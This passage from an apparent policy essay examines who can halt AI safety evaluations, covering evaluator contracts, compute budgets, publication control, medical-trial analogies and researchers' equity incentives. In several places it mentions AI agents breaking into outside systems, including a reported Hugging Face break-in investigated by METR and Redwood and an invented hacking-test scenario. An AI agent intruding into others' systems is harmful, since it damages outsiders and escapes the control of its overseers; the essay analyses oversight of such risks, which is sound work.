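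A person who openly releases a model has the reverse problem. They have complete control until release and almost none afterwards, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run, copy or alter them. The person who released the model can take down the download page and publish a warning, but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

The licence is a weak substitute. A licence usually depends on the copyright in the thing it covers, so if there is no copyright in the weights, there may be little to enforce. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who never agreed can get a copy of the weights. Henderson and Lemley point to image models whose licences ban harassment but which people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit by a model's creator to stop this.

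Under California's AI Transparency Act, if a company learns that a licensee has removed a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the model, but the files remain on their computer. Anyone who may later want to stop an open model therefore has to consider this limit of a legal recall before releasing it.

### Property and professional duty

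There is a good case for leaving ownership with the company. When an experiment harms an outsider, the victim needs one party that is clearly responsible and able to pay, and shared ownership would let each contributor blame the others. Company ownership also helps with security, because a company would struggle to protect a model that is good at hacking if hundreds of people were entitled to take a copy.

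Team size also matters. If everyone who worked on a model could veto its use, one person's objection could end a test that the others thought necessary for safety, so someone has to choose between them. This is the strongest part of the New Jersey court's argument, and it applies at least as well to AI as to medicines.

However, these arguments concern who controls the model and who pays for the damage, and they do not show that an employee may ignore a danger because the model belongs to someone else. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, expects its members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. Its 2018 code of ethics accepts that they may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing, but warns that misguided reports can also cause harm. The 2020 version of the code of IEEE, an engineering body, commits members to putting public safety first and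 promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey would probably have found both codes too general, as it found the Hippocratic oath. The ACM also expects members to follow their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. It expects them to consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and to accept responsibility if they do break it. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the researcher to bear the consequences. A researcher also does not need a licence from either body to work in AI, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence can no longer practise.

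Medical researchers have a more specific duty. Justice Pashman, who dissented in Pierce's case, cited the Nuremberg Code, the principles for experiments on people that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. It requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to end an experiment at any stage if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. The ACM and IEEE have no equivalent rule for AI evaluations, where the people at risk are often outsiders who never agreed to take part. A rule that specific would give researchers a stronger basis for a court claim than a general duty to avoid harm.

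### What a contract could grant

The New Jersey judges left employees free to sue over the express terms of an employment agreement, so a contract can give a researcher rights that the law otherwise would not. A clause that lets her pause a certain kind of run without asking would be far more useful to her than a share of the copyright. It would also remove most of the doubt that Thomas's case creates, because the company would have authorised the pause.

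The contract could also bar the company from dismissing her for pausing an experiment in good faith, even if she turned out to be wrong. It could let her leave a copy of the logs with an agreed lawyer, so she would not have to choose between taking them home and losing them. OpenAI already lets staff who receive its most severe alerts end an experiment, but under a company policy that it can rewrite on its own. Changing a contract normally requires both sides to agree.

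Staff at Google DeepMind in London are collectively seeking one such right. Their demands in May 2026 included an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They were mainly concerned about military use of Google's AI rather than unsafe evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

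Talks did not settle the matter. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The company said it had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed a WIRED report. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December a vote covering about 1,200 employees was approaching, and that the organisers wanted a collective agreement that would let staff refuse some projects for ethical reasons.

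Such a clause could give these employees more protection than the New Jersey court gave Pierce, because they could refuse without pointing to a law the project would break. But it would not give them stop authority. If Ines refused to work on the hacking test, the 400 copies would keep running, and her manager could ask someone else to watch them.

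## Finding out who pays for the experiment and what the payer controls

A company can end an evaluation by withholding the computing power, staff, time or suitable copy of the model that it needs, without forbidding the work, dismissing anyone or going to court. Whoever pays for these resources is the experiment's sponsor, which inside an AI company is nearly always the company itself. An outside evaluator may get its money elsewhere, but it still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model and often to publish what it finds.

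### Computing power

Testing agents takes a lot of computing power, because testers run many copies of a model and let each one work for hours or days. Suppose Ines's manager cuts her budget from 400 copies to 40. She can still run the test, but she will probably miss behaviour that only one copy in several hundred shows. If the manager limits how long each copy can reason, the model may fail tasks it could otherwise have solved, and look safer than it is. If her allocation expires at the end of the month, she may also run a test she would rather postpone, because she could lose the whole experiment by pausing for two weeks to fix the sandbox.

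In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites around six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share.

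By their account, OpenAI decided each quarter how much computing power every team would get, and gave Superalignment far less than it had promised. The team could ask for more during the quarter, but senior managers routinely refused. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it could not pursue its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

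OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones. A company that sincerely holds this view has a reason to move computing power away from a team like Superalignment, but the view doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the team 20%.

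The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect equal shares each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That amount would fit the second schedule, which is the interpretation most favorable to OpenAI, when the company closed the team. A researcher relying on such a promise needs to know how much computing power it currently provides.

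### Time before launch

A launch date limits which evaluations are possible. Automated tests can usually be finished in time, but slower work, such as a study of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, may not be. A deadline can also force researchers to start a run too early. Ines's company plans to release its model in ten days, so if a proper check of the sandbox takes a week, she may skip the check and start the test.

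In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this "reckless". When another reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

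OpenAI has reported longer access to an earlier model, GPT-4o. More than 100 outside testers had access to versions of it for several months before its launch, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The two accounts concern different models and may also measure different things, since a tester can have months with a series of unfinished versions and only days with the released one. METR's work on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 falls in between, with four weeks from first checkpoint to release.

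A company that automates a test may finish in a day what used to take weeks, so less time does not always mean worse testing. But automation doesn't help much when a tester needs to work out what a strange result means.

Some evidence suggests that people at OpenAI can now get more time. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which is critical of the oversight of OpenAI, welcomed this but noted that details of when and why were missing. A tester who wants another week would first have to persuade someone to take the request to the committee.

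### Access and staff

A company can limit what an outside test reveals by supplying only the public version of a model and keeping a more compliant copy for its own testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside organisations versions of GPT-5 with fewer safeguards and let several of them read the model's reasoning. But by default OpenAI offers models it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when it considers this necessary.

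The sponsor can also change what it asks outsiders to do. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the largest companies have the equipment. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, but people who only review an experiment may miss dangers it wasn't designed to find.

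Limited access also affected the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so few people and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

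A company can also end a project by moving its staff. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it reassigned the remaining members to other teams. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the people who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had changed roles within the past year. The newspaper presented this as part of an overhaul of research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold is not a safety evaluation, and companies have to be able to change strategy. But if only one person fully understands a test, reassigning that person may be enough to end it.

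### Permission to publish

Control over publication can affect an experiment before it begins. A researcher who expects the company to block an embarrassing result has less reason to look for one, and may choose a question the company will be happy to see answered.

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru is an early example of a company controlling research it pays for. In 2020, Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions, including being told who had objected, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her.

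Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, wrote that Gebru's team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, but that reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it left out relevant research. Both criticisms may be fair, but missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper rather than withdraw it. The paper appeared in 2021.

Google DeepMind later tightened its own publication rules. In April 2025, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers sometimes delayed papers by up to six months and blocked others, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says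 the papers held back reportedly included some that showed Google's models performing worse than others and some on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

Google has an obvious commercial reason for some of this, since a rival can use a published method for free. That reason applies much more to a new training technique than to a test in which Gemini did badly.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. This dispute was about jobs and the economy, so it is only indirect evidence about safety evaluations. In August 2026, OpenAI let METR publish a detailed and embarrassing account of what OpenAI's agents had done,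 although OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation.

### Contracts with outside evaluators

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the organizations that tested its o3 model before release: the US and UK government institutes for AI safety, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The government institutes are publicly funded. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using the model, but some decline payment.

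OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but evaluators who want another contract still have a reason to soften their findings. Charnock and colleagues warn of this risk, and say that evaluators may also soften their findings if they become close to a company's staff. Evaluators who refuse payment have a weaker reason to do so, because the company can still invite someone else next time.

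OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One lets testers use their work for non-commercial research, but only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. It treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, along with anything the tester creates by using them. The contract's terms are confidential too, so a tester may need permission even to explain the restrictions.

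A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester wants to publish. Oddly, this means a tester's findings stay confidential if they lead OpenAI to shelve a model, but some of the work becomes easier to publish if the tester finds nothing alarming and OpenAI releases the model. The definition also covers individual versions, so results from an early checkpoint may stay confidential even after a later version goes on sale.

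OpenAI describes these excerpts as illustrative, so some evaluators may have better terms. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. OpenAI also has a good reason for these duties, since it could hardly share unreleased models and internal test results without a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and correct factual errors, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments after such a review.

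Contracts can also limit timing. OpenAI first agreed to two days of on-site work by METR and Redwood, then allowed two more visits, for a total of six days, when the investigators needed to clarify questions and address gaps in their draft. If OpenAI had refused, the investigation would have ended on schedule with those issues unresolved. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that decides case by case when to invite evaluators may invite them mainly when it expects favorable results.

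### Evidence from medicine

AI research has no evidence comparable to medicine's on whether a sponsor's money affects the result. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A risk ratio of 1.27 means a finding was 1.27 times as common in the industry-sponsored studies.

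| Finding | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

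The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that standard quality checks do not detect.

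Part of the difference may be innocent, because manufacturers prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Less innocently, they may also choose a weak competitor to test against. The risk ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations. Conclusions that do not match the results are harder to excuse, though only six papers measured this.

More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that about 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of trials funded by industry and other sources (odds ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4).

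If sponsorship affects AI evaluations in a similar way, someone would have to check not only that a test ran correctly but also why the company chose those tasks, that version of the model and that date. But it would be a mistake to apply Cochrane's numbers to AI, because it isn't clear which results would favour the company. A drug company wants a trial to show that its drug works, whereas an AI company may want its model to look highly capable to customers and harmless to regulators, and a single hacking score affects both impressions.

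### Two trials that sponsors ended

Apotex, a Canadian drug company, stopped two trials after a doctor running them found a problem. The doctor, Nancy Olivieri, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Her 1993 contract for one trial let Apotex control how the trial's data was communicated for a year after the trial ended. A 1995 contract for the other trial had no such clause, but both contracts let the company end the trial at any time. This account comes from an inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

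In early 1996 Olivieri found that the drug seemed to lose its effect in some patients. The hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to tell them. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials on 24 May 1996 and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. The company argued that this was a scientific disagreement and that it could not allow her to pass on such information.

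Apotex later resumed supplying the drug, through an emergency programme, to patients who seemed to benefit. These patients were no longer in a trial, so the ethics board had lost its authority over their treatment. In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second possible risk, liver damage, and told patients and regulators despite further legal warnings. Apotex meanwhile continued to fund her former collaborator, Gideon Koren, who published favourable findings from the trial data without disclosing the company's support.

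The University of Toronto was negotiating a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex at the time. The CAUT inquiry found that neither the university nor the hospital gave Olivieri effective support until early 1999. An earlier review set up by the hospital had largely cleared the hospital and criticised Olivieri for failing to report the second risk to the ethics board. The inquiry rejected that criticism because there was no longer a trial to report on. Apotex accused her of breaking the trial's protocol. A critic in CAUT's *Olivieri report deemed one sided anti business* argued that the inquiry had avoided the central ethical problem.

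Olivieri wanted to warn her patients, and the sponsor used its power to stop the trials. An AI company could likewise end an evaluation that has started to produce unwelcome results. So a researcher who negotiates a right to pause a run should also ask what happens to the findings if the company halts it.

In the second case, nobody had seen the results, so there was no finding to dispute. CONVINCE tested verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, in 16,602 patients in 15 countries. Pharmacia, the drug's manufacturer, stopped the trial in 2000, two years early and after spending about $50 million. The lead researcher said the company gave only "commercial reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Journal Assails Company for Halting Drug Trial* (2003). Because the trial ended early, the researchers could not determine how verapamil compared with cheaper drugs.

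An editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association accused Pharmacia of breaking its promise to the patients. The journal's editor said she could understand the economic reasons for the decision but thought it was wrong. Pfizer, which had just bought Pharmacia, said it did not know enough to comment. The trial also had other problems. By its end, about 40% of patients in each group had stopped taking the study medication, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010).

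Commercial decisions end a fair number of clinical trials. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* covers 2,202 heart and circulation trials that stopped early. The most common reason, at 43%, was that too few patients had joined. Sponsors' business decisions accounted for 11.9%, and safety or ethical concerns for about 5%. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* covers 312 discontinued trials in China. Commercial or strategic decisions were the most common reason there, at 26.9%. These are the reasons people gave, and they may sometimes have cited a business decision when the drug's results were disappointing.

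Clinical trials are only partly comparable to AI evaluations. Patients in a trial accept risks partly because they expect the results to help others, so a sponsor that stops a trial for financial reasons betrays their trust. AI evaluations usually have no such volunteers, and they are much quicker to repeat. A test that a company cancels could run again within days if someone pays for it.

The sponsor's power is, however, more worrying in AI than in drug testing in one respect. A company that stops testing a new drug normally cannot sell it, because regulators require the evidence. An AI company can often release a model after cutting its evaluation short, so stopping early may save it time, even though it learns less about the model.

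### Remedies and their costs

Guaranteed computing power most directly addresses what happened to Superalignment. For a single evaluation, the guarantee could specify the amount, the dates and who may withdraw it. It should also stay in force if the experiment is paused, or the researcher will have a reason to keep an unsafe run going. *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency* concerns a similar idea in medicine, the role of ethics boards in making sure that a study has enough money. It cites a finding that 5.6% of adult cancer trials failed to finish because of an inadequate budget.

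The objection to guaranteeing a team computing power is that a company's needs change. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to find a lot of computing power for new monitoring, and rigid guarantees to other teams might have slowed this down. A company could keep the right to take computing power back in an emergency, but require the named person responsible for the decision to give the reason in writing. This would not fully protect the evaluation, but it would show who had ended it.

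A minimum testing period before launch would help with deadlines. Companies will object that a delay costs them money and may let a less careful competitor get ahead, and that testers can always think of one more test. A fixed minimum addresses the last complaint better than an open-ended right to more time. It would not help much if the tester finds something serious on the final day.

Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one company. Several companies, perhaps with governments and charities, would pay into a fund, and an independent board would choose the evaluators and the questions. The main weakness is that even an evaluator with its own money, like METR, depends on companies for access to their models, so pooled funding would work better if companies also agreed in advance to give that access. A voluntary fund could also lose a large contributor after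 one damaging report, and its board might know less than the company about which tests matter most.

The case for protecting publication rights is the strongest, because the sponsor has a clear interest in hiding a bad result. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the company remove a narrowly defined set of sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps control of the text and tells readers whether the omissions affect the conclusions. They also want contracts to protect evaluators from being sued for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed to reject any contract that lets a sponsor suppress or censor results.

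Some secrecy is still necessary, since a full report on a hacking test could teach people how to hack. A company might also respond to stronger publication rights by sharing less or by inviting no outside evaluators. As long as companies can choose whether to allow outside testing, an evaluator has to weigh a better contract against the risk of getting no access.

Even a researcher who manages to publish may need money for lawyers. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of an HIV vaccine that ended early because the vaccine worked no better than a placebo. The lead investigators refused to include an extra analysis they considered statistically invalid. The manufacturer, Immune Response, tried and failed to block publication, then claimed $7–10 million in damages from the investigators and their universities.

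## Working out what stopping costs the researcher

Researchers who stop a run risk losing a bonus, a promotion or the goodwill of their team, but most will never face a claim for damages. Even these smaller losses can lead a researcher to continue an unsafe test when the company would be better off stopping it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, Ines now has permission to halt her run. Halting would cost her company C = $200,000 in wasted computing power and a later launch. If the run continues, an agent will, with probability p, break into another firm's systems, which would cost her company H = $20 million. Halting would completely prevent that loss.

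Continuing the experiment loses the company pH on average, so the company gains by stopping when pH is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H. With these figures, C/H is 1%.

Ines would lose $20,000 by stopping, because her bonus depends on the launch. A break-in would cost her $40,000, so she gains by stopping only when p exceeds 50%. Outsiders have the most to lose. If the total harm is $100 million once their losses are included, the right threshold for society is 0.2%.

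| Whose interests | Cost of stopping | Loss if harm follows | Stop when p exceeds | Gain from stopping if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% | −$18,000 |
| Her company | $200,000 | $20 million | 1% | $800,000 |
| Society | $200,000 | $100 million | 0.2% | $4.8 million |

If the risk is between 1% and 50%, Ines's pay gives her a reason to act against her employer's interests, which the company could fix by changing how it pays her. If the risk is between 0.2% and 1%, the company does best by carrying on, even though stopping would be better for society, so giving Ines the same incentives as a shareholder would not help outsiders.

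Ines may care about the people whose systems are at risk, and many researchers would give up $20,000 to protect them. But a company that relies on that willingness asks its most conscientious employees to pay for its safety.

The example leaves out what the company would have learned from the test. If not having the result would later cause $1 million of harm to the public, the cost of stopping rises to $1.2 million and society's threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

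If Ines only pauses the run for a day, the company loses $20,000 and its threshold falls to 0.1%. But a pause may be just as bad for Ines as a longer stop, because a short delay could annoy her manager as much as a long one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of an AI researcher's pay is equity (shares or similar units in the company). Equity usually vests over time, meaning an employee earns the right to keep it by staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used equity that had already vested to discourage departing staff from criticising the company.

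OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even acknowledging the agreement would break it, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused risked losing their vested equity, and some had only a week to decide, Gizmodo reported. A California employment lawyer called such a threat to equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

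Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, had resigned in February and signed to keep the right to sell his equity.

After Vox published the story in May, Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them, so he had the chance to know, though he may not have read every clause.

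Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. The company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would release former employees from existing clauses unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

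These changes did not reassure everyone. In June, Saunders told TIME that he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars by giving an interview. A promise not to cancel units is worth much less to someone who cannot sell them. Resigning also remained expensive because, according to an exit letter from OpenAI (2024), the employee's units stop vesting on their last day.

Someone like Ines only wants to stop a run, but stopping it might start a dispute that ends with her leaving. The exit agreements applied to people who were leaving, so under the old terms she would then have had to choose between keeping quiet and risking pay she had already earned.

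### Unvested shares and public listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offering price of $83, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) estimates the average at nearly $44 million, though people who joined early probably have far more than recent recruits.

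For a single test, owning shares does little to give a researcher the same incentives as the company. If Ines held $44 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, she would own about 0.003% of it. Her portion of the company's $200,000 cost would be about $6, and her portion of its $20 million loss would be about $590. Adding these to her personal costs moves her threshold from 50% to 49.3%.

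The share price could matter much more, since a 1% fall would cost her $440,000, or 22 times her bonus. Prices can move by far more than 1%. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $97.17, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. Whether this makes her more willing to stop depends on whether a delayed launch would lower the share price more than a break-in would, and on whether she expects investors to hear about the break-in.

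Unvested equity creates a stronger reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion of paper gains on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. They could keep most of the remaining $46 billion or so only by staying. Suppose Ines has $5 million of unvested equity and thinks that halting the run adds one percentage point to her chance of dismissal. That adds $50,000 to $70,000 to her expected cost of halting, which is more than the $40,000 she would lose from a break-in. If she considered only money, she would let the run continue even if she were certain of harm.

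Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His decision not to wait is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what competitive pressure would lead to.

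Few of his colleagues have left. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, said that Anthropic's staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. This weakens the threat to resign, one of the few kinds of influence that researchers have without formal authority. The company still has reason to take that threat seriously. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that its filing for investors lists the possible loss of key staff as a risk.

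Wealth can also make a researcher bolder. Someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose a bonus, or a job. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell up to another 35% after its results for the 2026 financial year. So the listing may make dissent easier for people who joined early but do little for recent recruits. Nobody outside the company knows how many people are in each group. Hill estimated that about 5,100 employees had equity worth more than $1 million, while the research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million of vested equity.

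Some employees want their shares to go to charity, but they may still care about the price. Mint reports that Anthropic adds three shares for every one that long-serving employees pledge, up to half of their vested shares. If the share price falls by $1, the charity loses $4 for each share these employees have pledged.

OpenAI's employees cannot yet sell their equity on a public market. Altman said in September that listing the company in 2026 would be inadvisable, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, employees will probably need its cooperation to sell, and this dependence worried Saunders. Listing would remove much of it, although a listed company can still restrict when employees trade.

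### Promotion, reputation, loyalty and visas

A manager can see who built a successful model much more easily than who prevented an accident, because a necessary stop and an unnecessary one both end with no accident. A company that promotes people for visible achievements will therefore tend to favour builders over cautious testers, even if nobody intends it.

Cautious staff also worry about how others see them. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". He has an interest in saying so, but a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times offers some support. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying". A concern can be common inside a company while each person who might raise it with a manager expects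 to look extreme.

This fear has not silenced everyone. Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind all published warnings under their own names that week. By 28 July, 1,134 people from AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had also signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), 267 of them, or 24%, signed anonymously. They may have had various reasons, but people who feel free to speak usually give their names. Signing a statement about the whole industry is also easier than halting a test that one's own manager is waiting for.

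More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The sources were anonymous and may not be typical. But a tester who expects to be overruled has less reason to risk her reputation by objecting, even if she is wrong about her managers.

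A disputed dismissal can have a similar effect. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the allegation. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, so those colleagues now have to guess what might happen to them if they object.

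Loyalty to colleagues also makes the decision harder. If Ines delays the launch, her teammates may lose their bonuses too, after months of work. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a more principled argument from loyalty in 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public. He wrote that safety work depends on people trusting each other to keep confidences. This is a serious argument against going to a journalist, but it is weak against pausing a run, because a pause reveals nothing to outsiders. If anything, a team whose members trust each other should find it easier to accept a pause.

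Two researchers with the same salary and the same evidence can face very different consequences for stopping an experiment, because a researcher on a work visa who is dismissed may have to leave the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change immigration status. The government can add to the pressure. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI could lead to visa decisions affecting its employees.

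### Silence in other workplaces

Research on other occupations suggests that ordinary social consequences are enough to keep people quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. We cannot infer from these 40 interviews how common silence is in general or how many of the concerns were justified.

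Anaesthetists are a closer comparison, because they can refuse to go ahead with an operation that a surgeon wants to perform. *Production Pressure in the Work Environment* (Gaba, Howard and Jump, 1994) surveyed a random sample of anaesthetists in California. About half of those who replied had seen pressure on an anaesthetist compromise a patient's safety. Some 30% reported strong or intense pressure from surgeons to proceed with a case that the anaesthetist wanted to cancel. People with bad experiences may have been keener to reply, so the true figures could be lower. Still, many of these senior professionals found it hard to use their recognised power to refuse. Giving Ines the authority to stop a test might not change much if everyone around her wants it to finish.

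*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) compared companies that had misreported their finances with similar companies that had not. The misreporting companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the years of misreporting. Among them, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Managers may have used the options to buy silence, or optimistic employees may have failed to notice the fraud. In either case, equity did not make employees reliable at reporting misconduct. The effect on AI testers could be weaker, because financial fraud raises the share price until someone exposes it, whereas a dangerous evaluation usually does not.

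### When the researcher gains by stopping

The people who build a model can have a reason to stop a safe test. Suppose a colleague of Ines's helped train the model and will lose a $30,000 bonus if it scores badly. The first results are poor, and he notices a small fault in the sandbox. If he can halt the run and blame the fault, he keeps his bonus, even if continuing carries no risk of harm. He may also sincerely believe that the fault matters, because people are good at finding problems with results they dislike.

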